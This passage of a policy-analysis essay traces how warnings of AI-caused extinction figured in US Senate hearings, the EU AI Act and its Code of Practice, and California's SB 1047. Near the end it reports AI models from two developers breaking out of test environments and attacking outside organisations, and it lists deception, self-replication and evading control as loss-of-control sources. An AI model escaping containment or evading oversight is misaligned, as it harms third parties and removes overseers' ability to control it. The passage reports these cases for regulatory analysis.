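| Josh Hawley (Republican) | An invention like the atom bomb; later, rule by a few corporations | A right to sue AI companies |
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Mass unemployment in May; "potentially even human extinction" in July | An agency, licences, testing, audits and research on countermeasures |

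Kennedy came closest to the extinction claim in May, in the last of three hypotheses that he asked the witnesses to assume were true. The first two were that many members of Congress do not understand AI, and that they might rush to regulate it anyway and damage the technology. A senator who believes all three has reason both to fear AI and to oppose regulating it.

Altman answered Kennedy with the most detailed proposal of the day. He would create an agency to license any effort above a certain level of capability, write safety standards that included tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and require independent audits. Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so vast a technology. Altman replied that the licences were meant for future systems approaching artificial general intelligence, not the models of 2023. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the legal line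 should fall, Altman said the computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but he preferred a line based on capabilities, such as the ability to manipulate people or to help create new biological agents.

Graham supported the same measure for different reasons. He argued that people harmed by a product normally have a statute, a court or an agency to protect them, that ladders have to meet standards, and that nobody may build a nuclear power plant without a licence. His argument did not involve extinction. When Montgomery said that IBM saw no need for a new agency, Graham was openly astonished.

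### The second hearing, July 2023

The witnesses on 25 July were more closely associated with the extinction warning. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had both signed the pause letter, and Dario Amodei ran Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. The transcript is another volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). In his opening statement, Blumenthal said the witnesses had given fact-based views of the dangers, "potentially even human extinction: an existential threat". He said these fears could be addressed, and that he had concluded the country needed a regulatory agency that would also fund research on ways to stop an out-of-control AI. A few minutes later he added that the dangers were "not just extinction but loss of jobs".

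No other senator used the word that afternoon, and neither did the witnesses in their spoken testimony. Amodei divided the risks into short-term ones such as bias, medium-term ones from misuse, and long-term ones in which autonomous models might threaten humanity, and said he would concentrate on the medium term. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Its models could already supply some of the missing steps, though unreliably, and Amodei expected that they might supply all of them within two or three years. He called this a grave threat to national security, which the senators already had a duty to protect. He asked for secure supply chains, tests that a model must pass before release, and funding for research on testing.

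Bengio asked for licences, audits and research on defences against "rogue" AI. He calculated that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of about 100, but did not explain the calculation. Russell supported licensing and a national agency, and wanted the government to order companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules, for instance by copying themselves or helping terrorists make weapons. A company could not sell its system again until it had shown that the fault would never recur, so it would have to find out how the system worked. Russell thought this would move more private money into safety research than any public budget could provide.

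The senators spent much of the hearing on other subjects. Blumenthal's first question was about threats to the 2024 election because, he said, nothing focuses Congress's attention better. Amy Klobuchar asked about fake political videos and about scams that imitate a grandchild's voice. Marsha Blackburn asked about privacy and songwriters' earnings, and Hawley about Google's stake in Anthropic, the supply of chips from Taiwan and the low pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent material for ChatGPT. The senators asked more about present harms than about loss of control, though this was the hearing where extinction warnings should have crowded out present harms if they had that effect.

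Later that afternoon, Blumenthal tried to use the larger danger as a reason to legislate. He imagined a superhuman AI deciding by itself to make a pandemic virus or contaminate Washington's water supply, and said the witnesses' warnings ought to give Congress the "impetus" to create an agency. This was an attempt at legitimation, in the sense defined earlier, by a senator who could draft the bill.

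### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In July Blumenthal said he saw agreement forming on licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, independent testing and auditing, legal limits on AI in elections and nuclear warfare, and openness about when AI is in use. He and Hawley had already introduced a bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, which shields internet platforms from liability for what their users post.

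In September they published these ideas as a framework for legislation. An independent oversight body would license companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk settings such as facial recognition. Licensed companies would have to test their models before release, manage the risks and report incidents. The framework also covered liability for harm, limits on exports to rival countries, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children. It combined measures against frontier risks and present harms, and its headings did not mention extinction.

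The subcommittee's third hearing, on 12 September, came four months after Altman's testimony and considered legislation, including a licensing plan. *Oversight of AI* (2023), a memo by the Washington lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, lists oversight, labelling of AI content, children's safety, national security, jobs, competition and intellectual property as the topics that senators and witnesses discussed, but does not list human survival.

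### The forum on doomsday scenarios

The Senate also discussed the larger fears about AI at the AI Insight Forums, a series of mostly closed meetings that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held with invited experts. Miller (2023) noted in *Transcript* that the first forum took place the day after the September hearing. By December, catastrophic risk was on the official agenda, in a forum titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

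In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar disputed the fear that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. She was an invited expert representing the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology. She described three ways a "God-like" AI might cause such a catastrophe: by accident, through misuse, or by upsetting the balance between nuclear powers. She compared the fear with the alarm over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people thought might create a black hole and swallow the Earth. The accelerator started up in 2008 and no such disaster followed.

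The comparison has limits. Physicists had a well-tested theory for working out whether the collider was dangerous, while Omaar herself reports that experts no longer agree on which AI scenarios are plausible. She concluded that since policymakers cannot know which experts are right, they should fund an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, to define artificial general intelligence, test for it and raise the alarm if anyone builds it. Both believers and sceptics could vote for this plan. Companies would take part voluntarily, so it would not oblige any developer to do anything.

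Some politicians did ask for more. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a web page that accompanies a book arguing for a halt to superintelligence, quotes one who warned of a "digital god" and hoped to spend the day's discussion on specific policies to avert doomsday scenarios. The main product of the forums was a roadmap that Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in public spending on AI outside defence and left the committees to write safety laws.

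### Accepting the danger and dismissing a pause

In July, Blumenthal said of the pause letter's call to stop AI development for a while, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to the Gold Rush, with everyone trying to get to the gold and few law enforcers around. Neither of the letter's signatories on the panel had asked for a pause in his spoken testimony. Bengio's closest proposal was that governments should prevent companies from releasing more large models for anyone to download and modify.

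*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses the subcommittee's six hearings of 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony, by sorting passages of roughly three lines into themes. Leach found that senators took up three beliefs expressed by industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI carries American values.

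According to Leach, the first belief makes present harms seem worth accepting. Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems could not. Blumenthal left out that qualification when he spoke of curing cancer. Even Russell, who has spent a decade on the problem of controlling AI, put the value of success at $14 quadrillion or more. The second belief makes a pause look pointless. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the senators that the genie was out of the bottle, and Booker had used the same image. The third makes a pause look dangerous, because China would carry on. Chris Coons worried that Chinese systems would spread the values of the Communist Party.

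A senator who holds all three beliefs can take extinction seriously and still think a pause foolish. If AI is coming anyway, a pause takes the most careful developers out of the race without reducing the danger. On this view, the sensible response is to regulate the race, and Blumenthal asked for "a cop on the AI beat". In the terms of securitization theory, he accepted the threat but rejected the exceptional measure, a pause, in favor of permanent supervision.

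The weak point in this reasoning is its assumption that AI development cannot be stopped. Members of Congress who predict that Congress will not stop it are also partly deciding the matter, and witnesses had given the senators grounds to doubt the prediction. In May Altman said that the United States could set standards for the world because so few companies could make the necessary chips and it had power over them. In July Russell, just back from a visit to China, said that Americans had slightly overstated the threat from Chinese laboratories, which were mostly building inferior copies. When Booker said that nobody could put the genie back, Marcus answered that there were "more genies yet to come", including machines that improve themselves, and that people might never want to build those. Booker moved on to ask Altman why OpenAI was a nonprofit.

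Leach overstates her case in two places. She says that industry representatives "overwhelmingly" made up the witnesses, and she gives the figures as ten of sixteen in one passage and 21 witnesses in all in another. Her appendix lists 21 and classes eight of them (38 per cent) as technology industry alone. Adding everyone with a mixed or former connection to the industry brings the number to thirteen (62 per cent), close to the ten in sixteen. Industry was the largest group, but the thirteen include Marcus and Bengio, who asked for stricter rules than the companies did, and former insiders who came to the last hearing to discuss what they had seen. The hearing on journalism had no witness from a technology company.

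Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal was willing to consider regulation that would slow the technology or limit the companies' power. But both had endorsed an agency that could withhold or revoke a licence, which would slow a developer whose model failed its tests. Booker also followed his remark about the genie immediately with a question about how to form an agency. Belief in inevitability seems to have ruled out a halt but not regulation. Leach chose representative passages and did not count how often each belief appeared, so her study cannot show how much the three beliefs mattered relative to senators' fears.

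### Threat and risk in official documents

The hearings show only how senators and witnesses talked. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts by government bodies, technical organisations and the press, none of them a transcript of these hearings. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and looked at which codes occurred together. Some texts followed the threat logic and others the risk logic. Both researchers work at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, so they have a professional interest in the subject.

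The clearest contrast is between President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 and a 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress. "Regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of the codes in the order and 3.3 per cent in the report, while "militarization" made up 1.6 and 10.7 per cent respectively. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's job shapes its language and that the party in power may too, though they call the evidence on parties inconclusive.

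Some of the contrast comes from the documents' different purposes. An executive order tells agencies what rules to make, so it can hardly avoid regulatory language, while Congress set up the commission to think about defence. The report also appeared three years before ChatGPT. The figures describe the two documents well but give little evidence of how official language changed after the extinction warnings.

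The study found that technical organisations mostly spoke of humanity rather than the nation, which makes their statements attempts at macrosecuritization. It classes the Center for AI Safety's statement as threat-based because the statement names extinction and puts AI beside nuclear war. That classification is doubtful, since the statement names no enemy and uses the word "mitigating", which comes from risk management.

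### Reporting duties, licences and the outcome

The 2023 order required developers of models above a certain threshold to tell the government about their training and the results of safety tests. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider this ordinary politics, since drug companies and airlines make similar reports. They think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every model above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. The Blumenthal-Hawley plan comes close to such a system, though Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells do not use the word "licence".

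The July hearing supports the first half of the claim, because Blumenthal and the witnesses could make the case for mandatory accident reporting without mentioning extinction. He pointed out that airlines have to report accidents while AI companies could keep theirs secret, and asked whether the witnesses would favour a similar duty for AI. All three nodded. Amodei had said that many rules involve difficult trade-offs, but he did not think this one did.

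Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to report on their models, so Biden's executive order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the dangers it listed included help with biological weapons and models that evade human control by deception. The reporting duty was routine, and Congress could have imposed it through ordinary legislation. But under Floyd's test, a measure is exceptional if it turns an existing security apparatus on a new kind of problem, so even this modest duty is arguably a product of securitization.

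Graham and Marcus defended licences by analogy with power plants and medicines, which governments license without any emergency, so a senator could want a licence for ordinary reasons. Altman, however, justified licences by the power of future systems, and Hirono took them seriously only when the discussion turned to those systems. This fits the claim that licensing software needs a graver argument than licensing a drug. The claim remains untested because the Senate never voted on a licence. A legislature that adopted a licence for software without appealing to human survival would refute it.

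Congress passed no frontier-risk statute in 2023 or 2024, and bills on present harms did little better. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved four bills on the abuse of children online the week before Altman testified. In July 2024 the full Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made platforms protect minors, but the House never voted on it. Crowding out is a poor explanation for this record, because Congress left both kinds of measure unfinished and the bill on present harms got further. Legitimation is little better as an explanation, since the senator who spoke most openly of extinction could not turn his licensing plan into law. The reporting duty took effect by executive order, without Congress, and lapsed when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

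## The EU AI Act and its rules on systemic risk

While the Senate held its hearings, the European Union was amending the AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, both have to approve such a law, and they agreed on a text in December 2023. It put binding duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which Congress never managed to do. Negotiators settled those duties in the months when extinction warnings were most prominent, which fits the legitimation hypothesis, but the Act's drafting history supports it only in part.

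### How general-purpose models entered the bill

The Commission's 2021 proposal was a product-safety law that sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, put strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and border control, and left most others alone. A model that can write poems, computer code and rejection letters has no single use, so it did not fit the proposal's categories.

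The Council was the first to take up general-purpose AI systems. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was then chairing the Council's meetings, proposed a clause exempting them. France took the opposite position when it held the chair the following spring. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, the member governments agreed that high-risk duties should apply to general-purpose systems that other companies could build into high-risk products, once the Commission had worked out how to apply them.

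By then the governments had been arguing for a year about who in the supply chain should be liable. If only the company that sells a hiring tool is responsible for it, that company has to vouch for a model it didn't build and can't inspect. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, had campaigned since 2021 to bring general-purpose systems into the bill. People who feared extinction were therefore involved early, but the governments took up the supply-chain argument.

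Parliament changed its draft of the Act because of ChatGPT. In April 2023, three weeks after the pause letter, the two members steering the bill, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, published a reply with ten colleagues. They disagreed with the letter's more alarmist statements but agreed with its main point that very powerful AI needed political attention, and they promised rules for "foundation models", then a common name for large general-purpose models. Their reply is the clearest link on record between a warning about humanity's future and the Act's rules for these models. Parliament's committees approved the amendments on 11 May, nineteen days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement, so that statement cannot have caused them. The full Parliament adopted them on 14 June by 499 votes to 28.

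The amendments would have required developers to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, cut their models' energy use, and register the models in a public database. Companies whose models generate text or images would also have had to summarise the copyrighted material used in training. In the recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators give their reasons, Parliament pointed to the "power imbalance" between model developers and the companies that build on their models. Another amendment would have voided unfair contract terms that larger firms impose on small ones. The reasons on record for the 2023 text mostly concern ChatGPT's sudden success, market power and how to divide responsibility fairly.

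### The extinction statement in Strasbourg

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, read the statement to Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September and spoke of a narrowing window of opportunity. The speech came at a good time to influence the bill, since the next round of negotiations was due on 2 October, as Mangin reported in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*.

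Von der Leyen had the standing to call for action, a threat to point to and an audience that could legislate, but she did not ask for an exceptional measure. She urged members to adopt the rules already before them as soon as possible. She also proposed an international scientific panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and offered start-ups time on European supercomputers. Kayser-Bril drew attention to her praise for voluntary rules in the same speech, but she wanted companies to follow the Act's principles voluntarily only until it took effect, and she had already asked for the binding law. None of her requests would have made the duties on general-purpose models stricter.

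Earlier in the address she had promised proposals to cut companies' reporting obligations by 25 per cent. Three years later, the effort to reduce reporting changed the Act more visibly than the quotation about extinction had.

### The resistance of France, Germany and Italy

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper they proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", with no sanctions at first, and argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both young companies hoping to compete with American ones, lobbied against the rules. The governments' case was about innovation and whether to regulate models or their uses. It would have seemed irrelevant to anyone who believed that a model might escape human control, because such a model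 would be dangerous before anyone applied it.

The compromise, which negotiators reached on 8 December after three days of talks, has two tiers. Every developer of a general-purpose model must produce documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for and reduce severe dangers. Observers thought the upper tier contained OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini, so a government protecting a European start-up had much less reason to object. But days later President Macron still complained that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced.

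France had accepted a narrower rule without accepting the premise that the models themselves were dangerous. In Roe's terms, the vote was mobilization without clear identification, the reverse of what happened in the Senate.

### What the Act means by systemic risk

Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the supply chain.

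Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, belongs in the upper tier. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model does not belong there. The Commission may also add smaller models, based on criteria that include the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU, a figure that measures commercial success rather than danger.

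Article 55 gives developers in the upper tier four further duties:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that stem from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement unit;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

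A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory with an upper-tier model must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The experts listed deception, self-replication and power-seeking among its possible sources.

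### Whether "systemic" is existential language in translation

These sources of lost control come from the research literature on extinction. Recital 110 of the Act also lists weapons of mass destruction, models that copy themselves, and control problems that arise when a model fails to follow human intentions. The Act offers some support for legitimation by the test proposed earlier, that recitals should tie the duties to severe harm. The fears of 2023 clearly influenced which dangers the legislators listed.

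EU legislators had used the phrase "systemic risk" before the AI Act. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires very large online platforms to assess systemic risks such as illegal content and threats to elections, and financial regulators had long used the term for failures that spread from bank to bank. In both fields it refers to harm that spreads through a network. Recital 110 of the AI Act accordingly lists disinformation and discrimination alongside self-replicating models, and it describes a chain reaction that could affect up to an entire city, which is a much smaller scale than an existential risk. The Act is also concerned with harm to the EU's market and public rather than to humanity, and it never uses the word "extinction".

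Sartori's question is what a term excludes. For "systemic risk," the compute threshold draws a sharp line between models. Among harms, the phrase "society as a whole" excludes almost nothing, and most of the exclusions come from the requirement that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. That requirement affected how the experts drafted the Code. Their first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. By the third draft, in March 2025, they had moved risks to fundamental rights to a list that companies only had to consider. Several members of Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that the change was dangerous and undemocratic.

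The change removed discrimination from a list of mandatory subjects but kept loss of control, which makes it the best European evidence for crowding out in the text of a rule. There is a legal argument for the change, since a small, cheap model can discriminate as badly as a large one and other parts of the Act deal with biased hiring or lending systems. But the change also made the protection of people facing biased systems depend more on the Act's high-risk duties, which the legislators later postponed.

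Some critics think the Code weakened the idea of extinction as well. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compared the Act and the Code with the ethics guidelines that a Commission expert group wrote in 2019. They coded each document on eight points, including who is responsible and what sort of risk AI poses. They found that the Code describes a danger that companies should manage by testing, documenting and reporting, and accept once it falls below a threshold they set themselves. The 2019 guidelines gave much more space to environmental and social well-being. Oleart and Flores Moleón go too far in claiming that the Act nowhere acknowledges AI's environmental impact, since the Act requires developers to document their models' energy consumption. Still, their reading closely fits Corry's riskification, with the regulated companies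 taking most of the precautions.

Boine argues in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* that beliefs about what AI is determine what the rules cover. The Act reflects two such beliefs. Its high-risk chapters treat AI as a product with a purpose, and its systemic-risk chapter treats it as a capability that may do things nobody intended.

### What studies of parliaments and policy texts found

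Narratives about AI in European Parliament documents barely changed from 2020 to 2024, even after ChatGPT, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a summary of research by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, written by CAIS, the German institute where Goldmann works (unconnected with the Center for AI Safety). Members described AI as having great potential, the actors governing it as well-meaning, and coordinated regulation as effective. If extinction warnings had changed how European legislators thought, these documents should show it.

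In *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, a conference abstract about a related project, Goldmann compares 18 documents from the European Parliament with 25 from the German Bundestag and codes about 1,400 narratives by hand. In her preliminary findings, "stories of control", in which AI raises problems that policy can handle, dominate in both parliaments. After those, the European Parliament's documents more often contain stories of improvement, and the Bundestag's more often contain stories of decline.

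If Parliament had been convinced that humanity might soon die out, its documents would presumably have emphasized decline more and control less. The stability therefore counts against the idea that the warnings securitized AI in Parliament. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that warnings helped particular clauses to pass. Eighteen documents is also a small sample, and official documents tend to use calmer language than the arguments that produced them.

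Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *When Politicians Talk AI*, used a much larger body of material, speech transcripts from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. They used software to group passages by topic, and two coders then independently sorted the groups into themes, as *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes. Talk about AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of speeches on ethics and regulation. Members of Congress emphasised defence, Singapore's members the economy and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament ethical governance. Members of the Swiss assembly said less, mostly about regulation.

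This is compatible with Goldmann and Plümer's result, because members can talk far more about a subject while telling the same stories about it. The rise in speeches on ethics is also hard to reconcile with crowding out, at least in its simplest form. But neither study can isolate the effect of extinction warnings, because the pause letter and the extinction statement followed ChatGPT within about six months, and a comparison of debates before and after ChatGPT can't separate the effects of the three.

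Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, turned from debates to official policy texts of 2023 to 2025 in the EU, the United States and China. They asked which words keep company with "safety". A program moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and scored each pair of words by

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] ÷ −ln p(x, y),

where p(x) is the probability that a window contains word x and p(x, y) the probability that it contains both words. The score is 0 if the words appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they never appear apart.

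| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest word to "safety" | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |
| Next closest | security (0.319) | reliability (0.342) | evaluation or testing (0.226) |
| Best-connected term in the network | high risk | risk | safety/security, a single word in Chinese |

The most influential terms in the EU texts were procedural, such as "conformity assessment", the check that a product meets the rules before sale. Guo and Zhang conclude that governments have responded to the same alarm about AI by treating AI differently, in the EU as a product that officials certify, in the United States as a system that engineers make reliable, and in China as a service that must not disturb social order.

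Guo and Zhang's European result partly reflects drafting habits. "Health, safety and fundamental rights" is a stock formula in EU law, and it recurs throughout the Act and its 2026 amendment, so "health" would score highly whatever legislators thought about AI. Most of the Act is about high-risk systems, so the short chapter on systemic risk can hardly affect the average. Guo and Zhang assume that governments have securitized AI, so their results cannot test whether that happened. The results do show that the EU's legal vocabulary left little room for presenting AI as an emergency.

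### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The Act took effect in stages, and the EU changed the timetable in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly gave companies more time to comply with the high-risk rules, which cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and, for some users, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The delay affects areas including employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the legislators did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the existing bans.

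| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including systemic risk | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Bans on manipulative systems and social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are talking to a chatbot; labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on sale |
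| Ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring, schools and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Protection against biased hiring software was delayed by sixteen months while the rules on loss of control went ahead, which appears to fit the crowding-out hypothesis. But the legislators gave other reasons for the delay. In recital 40 they blame late technical standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, and in recital 2 they add "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". None of the regulation's 47 recitals gives severe risk from powerful models as a reason to wait.

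Other evidence confirms that implementation was late. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk, its second missed deadline, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would serve as the contact point.

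The model rules needed much less preparation than the high-risk rules. They apply to a handful of companies, one office enforces them, and the Code was ready by the time the duties began. The high-risk rules depend on standards bodies, 27 governments and thousands of firms, many of them European and able to complain to their own ministers. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules, but they got a delay only for the high-risk ones. Legislators may have thought severe risks too serious to postpone. A simpler explanation is that the model duties had already been in force for three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025.

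Work on the Code may still have crowded out work on the high-risk guidance, because the Commission's staff had to produce both. Showing this would require figures on how the AI Office divided its staff between the two tasks. The new bans are evidence against crowding out. When legislators amended the Act in 2026, they outlawed "nudification" apps, a present harm, and justified the ban by citing the abuse of women and children.

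The legislators also hurried the Omnibus, which took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, compared with more than three years for the Act. It entered into force three days after publication, "as a matter of urgency" according to recital 46. Roe treated fast-tracking as a sign of extraordinary politics, but here the urgency came from a compliance deadline on 2 August.

### Enforcement since August 2026

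The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began that day. It may demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It may also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's announcement listed loss of human control among the risks that the most advanced developers must address, along with cybersecurity, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. In the Omnibus, legislators had told the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff and funding.

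In July, days before the powers began, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Gao, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, with extra questions under Article 55 for those in the upper tier, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-outs, and lawyers immediately disputed whether the Act applied, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain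 under human direction’*. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Nobody had yet paid a fine under the model rules.

The legal dispute arises from the Act's origins in product law. Legislators exempted research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, because an unsold product normally harms nobody. Yet Article 55 obliges developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission can argue that a developer who fails to foresee a break-out has not met this duty. The companies can answer that the Act protects the safety of the market, which a model in a laboratory has not reached. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether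 a test meant to stay inside a closed environment becomes a real-world test when the model gets out. Those who warned of extinction in 2023 worried about this stage, when a developer is still training or testing a model and has not yet decided to sell it.

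## California and New York, 2024 to 2026

The EU covered frontier models in one chapter of a broader law, while California legislators wrote a separate bill for them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature passed it that August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and exactly a year later he signed a milder bill by the same senator, SB 53. New York's legislature passed a strong frontier bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to rewrite it to be more like California's law. The drafts, committee papers and veto message are public, so we can compare what legislators said about catastrophe with the duties they were willing to impose.

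### What SB 1047 would have required

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reported in June that the strongest models at the time had used about a tenth of that computing power.

Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called "critical harm". The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), lists four kinds:

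- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- the same toll from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", and the fourth item left the list open.

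Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in the means to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. Before release, it would have had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and it could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rent out very large computing clusters would have had to check who was buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

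The bill held developers to a duty of "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. The June draft had required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk, which is closer to a promise about the outcome. The attorney general could seek a penalty if a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation, according to the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, that meant up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a repeat.

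### How each side spoke of catastrophe

The link between the extinction warnings and this bill is more direct than anything in the EU's record. One of the bill's three official sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction. The Assembly committee's staff opened their analysis with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The staff also reprinted the Center's sentence and much of the pause letter, and called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight given that danger. They noted that California's legislature had endorsed the Asilomar Principles, a list of guidelines for AI research, in 2018. One principle is to recognise that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential".

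Wiener's statement in the same document is much calmer. He wrote that the state had seen the consequences of "the unchecked growth of new technology" over the past decade and should apply that lesson to AI. The bill's findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not extinction. An Assembly member could therefore support SB 1047 as a defence of humanity, a defence against terrorists or a late response to the mistakes made with social media.

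The committee's staff combined warnings of the gravest possible danger with modest claims about the remedy, which is riskification in Corry's sense. They insisted that the requirements were "not onerous", that the bill created no licensing regime and that it banned no model for its size alone.

Opponents mostly argued about whether the bill would work. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that an early draft exempted models with no hazardous capabilities but made developers show this before training, when there was no model to test. The committee agreed and deleted the exemption. The Chamber also feared that the bill would require developers to be able to shut down copies that other people had downloaded, which would make it impossible to share models openly. The committee limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control.

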